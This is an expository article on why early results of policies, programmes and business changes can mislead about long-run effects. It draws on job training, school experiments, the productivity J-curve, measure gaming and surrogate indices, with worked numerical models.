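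### Effects that appear late

The benefits of job training tend to appear late. *What Works* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) pooled more than 200 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people around the world. Average effects were close to zero in the short run and more positive two to three years after the programme ended. The gains were larger for programmes that taught skills, and for women and people who had been out of work for a long time.

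An average effect can rise over time without any programme improving, if researchers mostly extend the studies of successful ones. The same team's earlier review, *Active Labor Market Policy Evaluations*, partly avoids this problem because about half of its 199 estimates, drawn from 97 studies, had both a one-year result and a result from two or three years after the programme. Training looked better at the later date there too. Most evaluations in this field are not randomised, so some estimates will be wrong, but an error would have to grow with time to create this pattern. An employment agency that judged training schemes by their first year would probably close some that would have worked later.

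The US housing department's Moving to Opportunity experiment took longer to show a benefit. Between 1994 and 1998, it enrolled about 4,600 families from public housing in poor areas of five large cities. A lottery decided which families would receive vouchers to help them rent in neighbourhoods with less poverty. Early studies found that parents who received vouchers earned no more than those who did not.

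*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) used tax records to follow the children into adulthood. Those who moved before age 13 earned more, were more likely to attend college and were less likely to become single parents. In their mid-twenties, the young movers whose families had used a voucher restricted to low-poverty areas earned about 31% more than comparable children in the control group. The effects were slightly negative for children who moved as teenagers, perhaps because the move disrupted their schooling and friendships.

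The early studies found no rise in the parents' earnings, and those earnings did not rise later either. But the children who gained most were too young to have earnings when those studies came out, so better early data on the parents could not have shown the children's gains.

The gains also declined with the age at which children moved, which fits the idea that each extra year in a better neighbourhood helps. This pattern makes it less likely that the result depends on a convenient cut-off at 13, although dividing a sample by age does give researchers more chances to find a result by luck. Combining all ages would have hidden much of the benefit, because the losses among teenagers would have offset part of the gains among younger children.

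### Effects that vanish and return

Some of the most famous school programmes lost their effect on test scores but later benefited pupils as adults, according to a review summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational Intervention Effects*. The largest such experiment was Project STAR, which began in Tennessee in 1985. From kindergarten to third grade (roughly ages five to nine), it randomly assigned 11,571 pupils and their teachers to small classes of about 15 pupils or regular classes of about 22 within their schools.

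Children in the small classes, and those with the best teachers, did better on tests in the early grades. The advantage had disappeared by seventh or eighth grade, around age 13. The economist Raj Chetty told *Harvard Magazine* he was surprised that it "comes back in adulthood".

Which effects reappeared later depends on the treatment. In *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) linked the pupils to records of their earnings at 27. Pupils from small classes were more likely to attend college, but the study found no significant effect of class size on earnings. The earnings estimate was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful gain or loss.

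The evidence on earnings concerns class quality, which the researchers measured by how well a pupil's classmates scored at the end of the year. Because pupils were assigned to classes at random, high-scoring classmates indicated a good teacher, a good mix of children or something else that helped the whole class. Pupils in such classes earned more at 27, although the effect on their own test scores had faded. A school cannot easily copy this result, because the measure does not show which feature of the class helped.

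In this experiment, test scores at the end of kindergarten were a better guide to later results than test scores eight years later. Being in a good class raised kindergarten scores, which correlated strongly with adult earnings. An official who waited until eighth grade for more certainty would have found no significant effect on test scores and might have cancelled a programme that worked.

In eighth grade, pupils from better classes did still have stronger non-cognitive skills, such as effort and behaviour. According to J-PAL's summary of the study, these skills explained more of the later gain in earnings than test scores did. The effect may therefore have continued throughout, in a form that the tests did not measure. But in the collection of trials that Watts and colleagues used, effects on social and emotional skills faded about as fast as effects on cognitive ones. This gives little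 support to the view, which the eighth-grade finding has encouraged, that programmes should aim at character instead of academic skills.

### An early gain that became a loss

Tennessee also produced the best-known case in education of an effect that changed sign over time. In 2005 the state launched a free pre-kindergarten programme for four-year-olds, mainly from low-income families. Where applicants outnumbered places, researchers used a lottery. *Effects of a statewide pre-kindergarten program on children's achievement and behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 applicants through sixth grade, about seven years after they would have left the programme.

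At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, children who had attended did considerably better on tests of literacy, language and mathematics. Their advantage disappeared by the end of kindergarten, and by the end of third grade the effect was "slightly negative". In sixth grade, the children who had won places scored lower on the state's tests than those who had not, and the gap was wider than in earlier grades. Durkin and colleagues also found that those who had won places committed more disciplinary offences, attended school less and used special education more, though they were no more likely to repeat a year.

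The evidence for the later harm is stronger than the evidence for the early gain. The sixth-grade comparison used the lottery and state records for almost 3,000 children. The early comparison covered a smaller group whose parents had agreed to extra testing, and it compared children who attended with children who did not. Families who take up a place may differ from those who do not in ways that affect how their children learn. The two comparisons also used different tests. The early gain could have been smaller than the first results suggested, which would make the reversal smaller too.

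The study measured the effect of a place in the state's programme compared with whatever families arranged instead, which was sometimes another preschool. Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* reports that about a third of the children who missed out went to private preschools, Head Start (the federal programme for poor families) or both. If these alternatives were unusually good, the state's classrooms could look harmful even if they were better than staying at home.

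The journal later corrected two supplementary tables in which the researchers had coded the treatment backwards. Such an error could raise doubts about the study's main finding, a negative effect, because backwards coding flips the sign of an estimate. However, the correction notice places the error in the supplementary material.

The Tennessee pre-kindergarten children's sixth-grade results may not predict how they will do as adults. The good classes in Project STAR also looked ineffective on tests at about that stage, but their effect later returned. However, pupils from those classes showed better non-cognitive skills, while the Tennessee children got into more trouble and missed more school. If behaviour explains why the STAR effect returned, a similar recovery is less likely in Tennessee.

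### How common is each path?

Nobody seems to have counted how often the early effects of policies fade, grow or reverse. The 19% figure from Watts and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only education, only effects that started fairly large, and only the first year. Other fields have averages and famous examples, but these don't show how likely each outcome is for a new programme.

The famous examples are a poor sample of programmes because long follow-ups cost money, and funders are more willing to pay when the first results are impressive. Watts and colleagues found that trials with later follow-ups had begun with larger effects. Large early effects are partly luck, so choosing trials this way makes fade-out look more severe than it would across all programmes. It also hides effects that appear late, because few people return to a programme that seemed to do nothing. Moving to Opportunity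 was an exception because it was a large government experiment and researchers could trace its families through tax records.

Publicity also makes early results look less reliable than they are, because a reversal like Tennessee's makes a better story than a reading programme whose effect halved as expected. Suppose that early and late results agree for 900 of 1,000 programmes and conflict for the other 100. If the public hears about 5% of the agreements and half of the conflicts, it will know of 45 agreements and 50 conflicts. Early results would then seem to be wrong more often than right, even though they were right nine times out of ten. The true proportions are unknown.

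Using tax or school records can reduce the problem of losing track of participants, because researchers do not have to choose which ones are worth finding. J-PAL reports that some survey teams reached 83% or even 94% of their original sample after more than a decade, while others lost around 40%. If the most successful participants move to a city and drop out of the survey, a lasting benefit will look as if it has faded.

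Across long-run studies, J-PAL finds that programmes that build human capital (people's skills, education and health) seem to have more lasting effects, while the gains from simple cash transfers largely fade once people have spent the money. This pattern fits the job-training results, but it is too broad to help much with a single decision. Uganda's grants paid for vocational training as well as tools, and their effect on earnings still shrank. Nearly all the school programmes that Watts and colleagues studied were meant to build skills, and most of their effects faded too.

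There are also few long trials. *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) used nine to test whether early measures could stand in for late ones in development economics, and found that the early measures tended to underestimate the long-run effect.

### Elections before results

Elected officials have a reason to favour quick results, because they face voters before the slow ones arrive. Phil Bredesen was governor of Tennessee when the state launched its pre-kindergarten programme in 2005, and he had been out of office for four years when researchers published the first disappointing findings in 2015. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with presidential votes in US counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government paid for relief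 after a disaster, but not where it paid for preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. The government did not assign the money at random, so other differences between counties may explain part of the result. If voters do respond this way, a president who moves money from relief to preparation loses votes now, while most of the damage prevented would have occurred under later presidents.

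## Why do short-run and long-run effects come apart?

Even a perfectly measured early effect can differ from the long-run effect, because costs and benefits may arrive at different times and people may take a while to respond to an action. Preparing for disasters, for example, looks wasteful at first because the government pays immediately, while most of the damage it prevents would happen years later. Luck can also distort early results, which then regress to the mean. Early results can look too good or too bad, depending on the cause. A new technology often looks worse in its first year than it really is, while a cut in maintenance usually looks better.

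### Costs that come before benefits

Suppose a factory takes ten of its 100 workers off the production line for a year to redesign how the plant works. Output falls from 100 units to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the new design then raises output to 115 with the same 100 workers, measured productivity rises by 28%. Both figures are misleading because the accounts leave out the redesign, which the ten workers produced during the first year and which contributes to the extra output later.

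Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that the same thing happens across whole economies when firms adopt a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers. Economists usually measure total factor productivity (TFP), whose growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × labour growth) − (capital's share × capital growth)

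A new technology also requires trained staff and new ways of working. Official accounts mostly leave these intangible assets out of output when firms build them and out of capital when firms use them. While firms are building them quickly, the missing output matters more, and measured growth in total factor productivity is too low. Later the missing capital matters more, and measured growth is too high. The error is roughly J-shaped over time and disappears once investment settles at a steady rate.

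Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the size of the missing assets. If a firm's market value rises by more than its visible investment, they count the difference as intangible investment. After adjusting for intangibles linked to computer hardware and software, they estimated that US TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. These estimates imply that official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The method assumes that investors value firms correctly, and the evidence on mergers gives some reason to doubt this.

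Individual factories can suffer real productivity losses early on, in addition to apparent losses caused by measurement error. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau surveys to study manufacturers that adopted AI before chatbots arrived, for tasks such as spotting defects and forecasting sales. In 2021, plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity than otherwise similar plants. Firms that adopted AI between 2012 and 2017 also became about 2% less productive for each standard deviation of AI use. Adopters held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, which suggests they were reorganising production.

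Another estimate puts the loss at 44%, but only for plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the skills, about 3% of the sample. McElheran and colleagues do not present it as typical. Plants that expect to gain most from AI tend to adopt it first, which could hide losses elsewhere, so they compared plants whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. They assumed that this expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI. An April 2025 draft gave the loss as about 60 percentage points. Most of the difference is probably due to units, since the later estimate is −0.587 in logarithms, which converts to a fall of 44%.

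Firms that were using AI by 2017 and survived to 2021 grew faster over those years in sales, employment and output per worker. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker. This supports the J-curve, but the comparison leaves out adopters that failed, and fast growth after a dip may only bring a firm back to where it started. The data do not show whether or when the average adopter gained overall.

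When older plants adopted AI, they also tended to abandon good management practices such as tracking production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this explains roughly half of those plants' lost productivity. Abandoning these practices is not an investment, so there is little reason to expect that part of the loss to reverse by itself.

An early loss is therefore weak evidence of a later gain, since failed projects also begin with losses. In an MIT study, 95% of companies' generative AI projects produced no measurable profit within about six months. FCLTGlobal, which promotes long-term investing, responded by arguing for patience. Six months is probably too short to judge a large reorganisation. But a project that will never make a profit also looks unprofitable after six months, so the figure cannot show how many of the 95% will eventually succeed.

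Economists disagree about whether the US economy has reached the rising part of the J-curve. Brynjolfsson thinks it has. He estimates that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, which also notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the recent rise mainly to firms shedding, from 2022 onwards, surplus workers they had kept through 2020 and 2021. TFP, adjusted for how intensively firms were using their staff and equipment, grew by only 0.07% in the year to March 2026. This counts against Brynjolfsson's view, because the J-curve predicts unusually high measured TFP growth once the benefits arrive. The figure is consistent with an economy still in the early part of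 the curve, or one in which AI has had little effect. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also judge AI's effect on overall productivity to be small so far.

### Sales pulled forward

A temporary discount can raise sales this month by taking them from later months. If 100 people buy a car in August that they would otherwise have bought that winter, August sales rise by 100, winter sales fall by 100 and the total does not change.

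In the summer of 2009, the US government's Cash for Clunkers programme paid people to trade in old cars for new, more efficient ones. *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* (2012) compared places that had many eligible old cars with places that had few. Mian and Sufi estimated that the programme produced 370,000 extra purchases in July and August. Over the next ten months, the places with many eligible cars bought fewer new cars than the other places, which offset most of the increase.

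Moving sales from one month to another can cancel an early gain, but it cannot by itself reduce total sales. *Cash for Corollas* (Hoekstra, Puller and West, 2017) finds that the programme reduced total spending on new vehicles over ten months. Nearly 60% of the subsidies went to households that would have bought during the programme's two months anyway, and the other households bought at most eight months early. But the fuel-efficiency rules also steered buyers towards vehicles that cost $5,000 less on average. As a result, buyers bought about as many cars over the ten months as they would have without the programme, but spent less on them.

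### Novelty that wears off

People often try a new feature because it is new. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that show something is waiting. Sigerson and colleagues report that the badges at first raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. If novelty explains the whole decline, it accounted for almost two-thirds of the early effect.

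Novelty inflates an early result but normally doesn't change its sign, because the extra curiosity fades to zero and whatever lasting value the feature has remains. The experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data. Shrinkage matters most when a feature costs money to run. If Pinterest had needed a 4% gain to justify the badges, the early result would have led it to the wrong decision even though the effect stayed positive.

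### Running down a stock

Some actions produce a gain every month by slowly wearing down something valuable, such as customers' trust, machinery or employees' skills. A simple model shows how the steady gain can become a steady loss.

Suppose that an action, repeated every period, gives an immediate gain a and removes c units from a stock. Each period, the stock also recovers a fraction d of whatever it has lost so far. Each missing unit costs b per period. If D(t) is the number of units missing after t periods, then

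D(t) = (1 − d) × D(t − 1) + c, starting from D(0) = 0

effect in period t = a − b × D(t)

Take a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 1 and d = 0.05. After one period, one unit is missing. After two periods, 0.95 × 1 + 1 = 1.95 units are missing, and the effect is 1 − 0.1 × 1.95, or about +0.8, so a short test would find a large benefit.

The stock stops falling when recovery equals the drain, which means d × D = c, or D = c/d = 20. The long-run effect is therefore

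a − bc/d = 1 − (0.1 × 1)/0.05 = −1

The shortfall after t periods is D(t) = (c/d) × (1 − (1 − d)^t). The effect crosses zero when D = a/b = 10, half the eventual shortfall of 20. This happens when 0.95^t = 0.5, so t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 periods.

| Period | Units missing | Effect in that period | Total effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.95 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| 10 | 8.0 | +0.2 | +5.2 |
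| 13 | 9.7 | +0.03 | +5.5 |
| 20 | 12.8 | −0.3 | +4.4 |
| 30 | 15.7 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 19.9 | −1.0 | −62 |

The total stays positive until period 30, long after the action starts to do harm. If the periods are months, a manager who changes jobs after two years leaves with a good record, and a successor inherits the losses.

A manager can learn almost nothing about the long-run effect from the early effect. If the stock recovered at 20% per period instead of 5%, the effect after two periods would be 0.82 instead of 0.805, a difference too small for any ordinary experiment to detect. Yet the long-run effect would be +0.5 instead of −1. To predict the sign, the manager needs to know how fast the stock recovers, which a two-period test barely measures.

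Stopping the harmful action also makes results worse at first. If a firm stops after the effect has settled at −1, it loses the immediate gain of 1, while nearly all of the damage remains. Its result falls to −1.9 in the next period and takes about 14 periods to rise above −1. A manager who tries stopping for a few months will probably conclude that stopping was a mistake.

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe how firms get trapped by cutting back on maintenance and improvement. They drew on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from chemicals to telecommunications. In their model, output depends on how many hours people work and how much each hour produces. When a factory falls behind, supervisors can skip maintenance and use the time for production. Output rises at once because the machines don't deteriorate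 right away. Months later they break down more often, so the factory falls further behind and supervisors skip more maintenance.

An early gain may mislead managers about its cause. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who demands more output and gets the equivalent of six extra hours per worker per week. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less web-surfing. The other four come from cutting time spent on training and improvement, which the manager cannot see. The manager therefore overestimates the value of pressure by a factor of three and concludes that the workers had been slacking. When output later falls, more pressure seems like the right response.

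The chemical company Du Pont found in 1991 that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders. Yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. Earlier cost-cutting had reduced planned maintenance, so mechanics spent their time on repairs, which often cost more than planned work. Some Du Pont plants then adopted a programme to restore planned maintenance, and their direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%. At 23 comparable plants without the programme, costs rose by 7%.

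Rebuilding the stock made results worse at first, as the model predicts. At BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. Neither Du Pont's programme nor BP's was a randomised experiment. The Du Pont plants that joined may have had better managers, and BP announced during the programme that it would close the Lima refinery, which gave the remaining workers another strong reason to improve it. But the early rise in costs is hard to explain by better managers or harder work, and a firm that judged the programme after six months would have seen those higher costs.

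### Competitors and markets adjust

An advantage can disappear because other firms copy it. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 units a month at $10 each, and each unit costs it $8, for a profit of $2,000. It cuts the price to $9.50, sales rise to 1,500 and profit rises to $2,250. Then its rivals match the price and sales return to 1,000. The shop now earns $1,500 a month, $500 less than before the cut, and if it alone raises its price again, it will lose customers.

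A longer A/B test might not reveal the problem. If the shop offered the lower price to a random half of its customers, its rivals' price cuts would tempt both halves to leave. The half with the discount would still buy more, so the discount would keep looking profitable. The test compares two groups of customers who face the same rival prices, but the owner needs to know what those rivals would have charged if the shop had never cut its price.

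Some early advantages fade because rivals can copy them quickly. American Airlines launched its frequent-flyer scheme in May 1981, and United launched its own within weeks. Advantages that depend on equipment or know-how last longer because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, trying to match a rival's capital quickly raises a firm's costs. Gschwandtner finds that only about a third of a temporary profit lead remains after a year, which fits this account, although part of any such lead is luck.

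### People game the measure

Once people have a reason to raise a measure, it can stop predicting the long-run outcome. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, in work on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers use it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made the stronger claim, now called Campbell's law, that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor.

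Pupils who know more mathematics usually score higher on tests, so scores are a reasonable measure of knowledge. If teachers' pay starts to depend on scores, teachers may spend an hour a week on exam technique. Scores then rise while knowledge stays the same, which makes them a less reliable measure, an example of Goodhart's law. If that hour replaces mathematics lessons, pupils also learn less, which is Campbell's concern. Gaming therefore makes early results look better than they are, and it makes the real outcome worse when it displaces useful work.

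Repenning and Sterman found both kinds of damage. At a car company, production teams had to meet a daily target, the "pack count". A supervisor described team leaders who kept the line running even when a fifth of the output was scrap, because they would have missed the target if they had stopped to fix the fault. Elsewhere, engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". Each engineer overstated progress and hid known defects, hoping that someone else's problem would come to light first. Reported progress looked good, but the company discovered the defects late, when they cost far more to fix.

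People have little reason to manipulate a number before anyone rewards them for it, so a trial run usually won't reveal gaming. A measure that predicted well in ten years of old data can therefore fail in the first year that bonuses depend on it.

### Small gains and rare large losses

A strategy can look good for years because its largest loss has not yet occurred. Suppose that an investment earns 1% in an ordinary year but has a 2% chance each year of losing 60%. Its expected return is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 60, or about −0.2% a year. Yet the chance of ten years without a loss is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, and after 34 years about half of such investments would still not have had a loss.

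The expected effect is negative from the first year and never changes, but the early record is misleading because it probably doesn't include the large loss. Returns don't vary at all until that loss occurs. The usual check for luck relies on variation in returns, so it also fails, and a short record appears conclusive.

Long-Term Capital Management, a US hedge fund, returned more than 40% in both 1995 and 1996, then lost over $4 billion within a few months in 1998. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis similarly carried traffic for about 40 years before it collapsed in 2007, killing 13 people. *The Capability Trap* attributes the collapse to pressure to put short-run performance ahead of maintenance, while federal investigators mainly blamed steel plates that the original designers had made too thin. On either account, decades of normal traffic gave little indication of how close the bridge was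 to failing.

### Which mechanisms shrink, enlarge or reverse an effect?

An effect that only fades ends up at zero, so a gain becomes a loss only if the action also has a harmful effect that outlasts the gain or builds up over time. Worn-out machinery and the shop's lower margin are examples. An early loss becomes a gain only if the action builds something that keeps producing benefits after the initial loss has ended.

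| Mechanism | Early result is | What happens to the effect | Would a longer A/B test show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs before benefits | Too pessimistic | Grows, and may turn from loss to gain | Yes |
| Sales pulled forward | Too optimistic | Total shrinks towards zero | Yes, if it counts total sales |
| Novelty | Too optimistic | Shrinks but keeps its sign | Yes |
| Running down a stock | Too optimistic | Shrinks, and reverses if bc/d is larger than a | Yes |
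| Competitors adjusting | Too optimistic | Shrinks, and reverses if a cost remains | Usually not |
| Gaming the measure | Too optimistic | Shrinks, and reverses if gaming displaces useful work | Not if rewards start after the test |
| Rare large losses | Too optimistic | Expected effect stays the same, and the loss arrives later | Only if the loss occurs during the test |

Several mechanisms can operate at once. Novelty may raise a new loyalty scheme's early sales, and customers may buy now what they would have bought next month, while set-up costs reduce first-year profit. If these effects roughly cancel out, the early result could be close to the long-run effect by accident.

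The early effects of most product changes at internet companies do not seem to reverse. Sigerson and colleagues' experts considered reversals rare and thought they mostly involved content quality, pricing, and games that charge their players too aggressively. Such games and low-quality content fit the stock model well, since both can raise revenue or activity in the short run while reducing users' willingness to return. A small change to a page layout has no obvious stock to deplete, so an early gain from it is more likely to last.

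## Can early measures stand in for the long-run outcome?

An early measure can replace a long-run outcome only if it captures the treatment's full effect on that outcome. A measure that merely predicts the outcome can fail badly, as doctors learned from a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s.

### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate

After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, so doctors prescribed them and expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients who had already had fewer irregular beats while taking one of the drugs. Researchers randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

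In 1989, the year the researchers stopped giving patients these two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for a valid surrogate. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the long-run outcome, the criterion is

W ⊥ Y | S

This means that treatment and outcome are independent, given the surrogate. Once a patient's surrogate is known, learning which treatment they received does not improve the prediction of their outcome. The heart drugs failed this test because patients who took them had fewer irregular beats but died more often. The drugs must have affected survival in some way that the number of irregular beats did not capture.

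Regulators still approve some drugs because of their effect on a surrogate, with mixed results. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes one success and one failure. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it affected blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. The agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced plaque in the brain, but later results showed no benefit to patients, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

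### How the surrogate index works

A single measure rarely captures everything a social programme does, so Athey and colleagues combine several early measures into a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-run outcome. Their method needs both data from an experiment that is too recent to have long-run results and older records that follow people for long enough but do not show who received the treatment.

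| | Treatment | Early measures | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Known | Known | Missing |
| Older records | Missing | Known | Known |

Suppose a city tests smaller classes and wants to know how they affect high-school graduation. Its researchers first use older records to work out how test scores predict graduation. They fit a regression, which calculates the weights that best match the records. Each point in mathematics might add 0.4 percentage points to a pupil's predicted chance of graduating, and each point in reading 0.2. The researchers then use these weights to predict the chance of graduating for every pupil in the experiment, and compare the average prediction in small classes with the average in regular ones. If small classes raised mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 3, or 2.6 percentage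 points.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. In the table, X stands for characteristics people had before the treatment, such as age, and P for the dataset a person belongs to. Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes a person would have with and without the treatment, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding early measures.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) given X, in the experiment | Among similar people, those who get the treatment would have done no better or worse than the others anyway |
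| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y given S and X, in the experiment | Once researchers know the early measures, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome |
| Comparability | P ⊥ Y given S and X | People with the same early results have the same long-run prospects in both datasets |

Random assignment guarantees unconfoundedness. Surrogacy extends Prentice's criterion to several measures. Comparability could fail if, for example, the older records come from a boom and the experiment takes place in a recession. The older records must also include people whose early results resemble those in the experiment.

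A short derivation shows why these assumptions are enough. Leaving out X for simplicity, the average long-run outcome of the treated group is

E[Y | W = 1] = E[ E[Y | S, W = 1] | W = 1 ]

This line needs no assumptions, because an overall average is always the average of the averages at each value of S. Surrogacy makes the W in the inner average redundant. Comparability then lets researchers take that inner average from the older records:

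E[Y | W = 1] = E[ E[Y | S, older records] | W = 1 ]

The inner average is now the surrogate index, so in both the treated and control groups, the average index equals the average long-run outcome. Because assignment was random, the difference between the treated group's average and the control group's is the treatment effect.

### When the index misses a harm

Suppose a job programme raises first-year employment by 8 percentage points. In older records, each extra point of early employment goes with an extra 0.5 points ten years later. The long-run effect estimated with the index is therefore 0.5 × 8, or 4 points.

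Suppose the programme also leads some people to drop out of college, which lowers employment after ten years by 3 points. The true effect is then 4 − 3, or 1 point, but the estimate is still 4 because early employment does not reflect the harm. If the harm were 5 points, the true effect would be −1 and the estimate would still be 4. Enrolling more people would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

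Older records from people who never took such a programme don't show the harm. Even records that include the programme's participants would barely show it. Suppose that half the people in the records took part, but the records don't show which half, and that 48% of participants and 40% of the others had early jobs. Participants then make up 55% of the people with early jobs and 46% of those without. The harm falls almost equally on people with and without early jobs, so it lowers the regression's estimate only from 4 to 3.98.

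Adding college enrolment to the index would help because it captures the missing path. Athey and colleagues make the same point about online advertising. In records of informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. A misleading advertisement might attract many clicks but no extra buyers, so an index based only on clicks would overrate it. An index that also included time spent on the seller's website would probably be less biased.

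Researchers cannot use the two datasets to test whether the assumptions hold, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome. They can run a partial check by predicting an intermediate result. For example, they might use data from the first six months to predict employment in year two, then compare the prediction with the experiment's actual result. A good match makes a prediction for year nine more believable, but it would not reveal a harm that begins in year five.

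If surrogacy and comparability both fail, the estimate is still a valid treatment effect on the index. In the job example, the programme raised a weighted measure of early employment, but that increase is not a valid estimate of its effect on employment ten years later.

### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested their method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial of the programme provided nine years of results from four sites. The Riverside site encouraged participants to take any job they could find, while other sites emphasised training more.

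The researchers set aside Riverside's long-run results and tried to predict them using older records of 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them the trial had assigned to GAIN. They fitted a regression to these records to predict average employment over 36 quarters from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, along with background characteristics. They then applied it to 4,405 treated people and 1,040 controls in Riverside. In the experiment itself, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

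| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate of the nine-year effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. Projecting the average effect over those quarters forward would have given 11.7 points, almost twice the actual result, because Riverside's effect was large at first and then faded. This simpler method needed more than 25 quarters to get within two standard errors of the nine-year result, while the index needed five. For earnings, the six-quarter index predicted a gain of $239 a quarter, close to the true gain of $249, while the average gain over the first six quarters was $327.

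However, the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they knew the nine-year result. After two quarters, the index gave an estimate of 3.3 points, with a standard error of only 0.3. That small standard error would have made an official in the 1980s very confident in an estimate that was about half the true figure.

According to the abstract, the index reduced standard errors by 35%, as much as an ordinary experiment would gain from having about 2.4 times as many participants. The fall is even larger in the table of employment results, from 1.2 points to 0.6 with six quarters of data. An index can be more precise than nine years of real outcomes because it leaves out later events, such as illnesses and factory closures, that affect employment but are unrelated to the programme. If surrogacy holds, those events are only noise. The standard error doesn't include the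 bias that arises if surrogacy fails.

Athey and colleagues had the long-run results, so they could also test the assumptions directly. After adjusting for one quarter of early results, the programme still predicted 5.2 points of extra long-run employment, so one quarter of results missed most of its effect. After adjusting for six quarters, only 0.4 points remained, a difference that could easily be chance, which supports surrogacy. Comparability did not hold, because employment over the nine years was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early results and background. Predictions learned from the other sites were therefore too high for Riverside. The estimate of the programme's effect was still close, probably because the predictions were too high by about the same amount for treated people and controls, so the error cancelled out.

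If either assumption is dropped, the early data don't show whether the long-run effect was positive or negative. Without surrogacy, six quarters of data were consistent with any long-run effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. With surrogacy but without comparability, the range was −7.6 to +19.4 points.

Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, who had collected the nine years of data, reached a less reassuring conclusion about early results. They compared quick job placement with training, adjusting for differences between the people at each site. Quick placement had larger effects in the early years, but training later did as well or better.

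Early employment records are a poor way to choose between these two approaches. Someone still on a course after six quarters has no job, so looks the same in the records as someone who has failed to find one. An index would need to include skills or qualifications to tell them apart. Riverside was an easier case because its programme worked mainly by getting people into jobs quickly, which employment records capture well. Athey and colleagues conclude that a single index can also predict how long-run effects differ between sites, but the estimates in their 2025 article are for Riverside.

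They propose that researchers build a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in past experiments. An evaluator of a new job programme could then look up how many quarters of data were enough for similar programmes. GAIN would be one entry, most useful for programmes that resemble Riverside's.

### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The heart drugs in CAST are the standard example. Chen, Geng and Jia showed in 2007 that the paradox can occur even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. In 2013 VanderWeele identified three causes.

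One cause is a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate, like the 5-point loss from dropping out of college in the job example. The heart drugs could trigger dangerous heart rhythms, and this harm evidently outweighed any benefit from suppressing the irregular beats.

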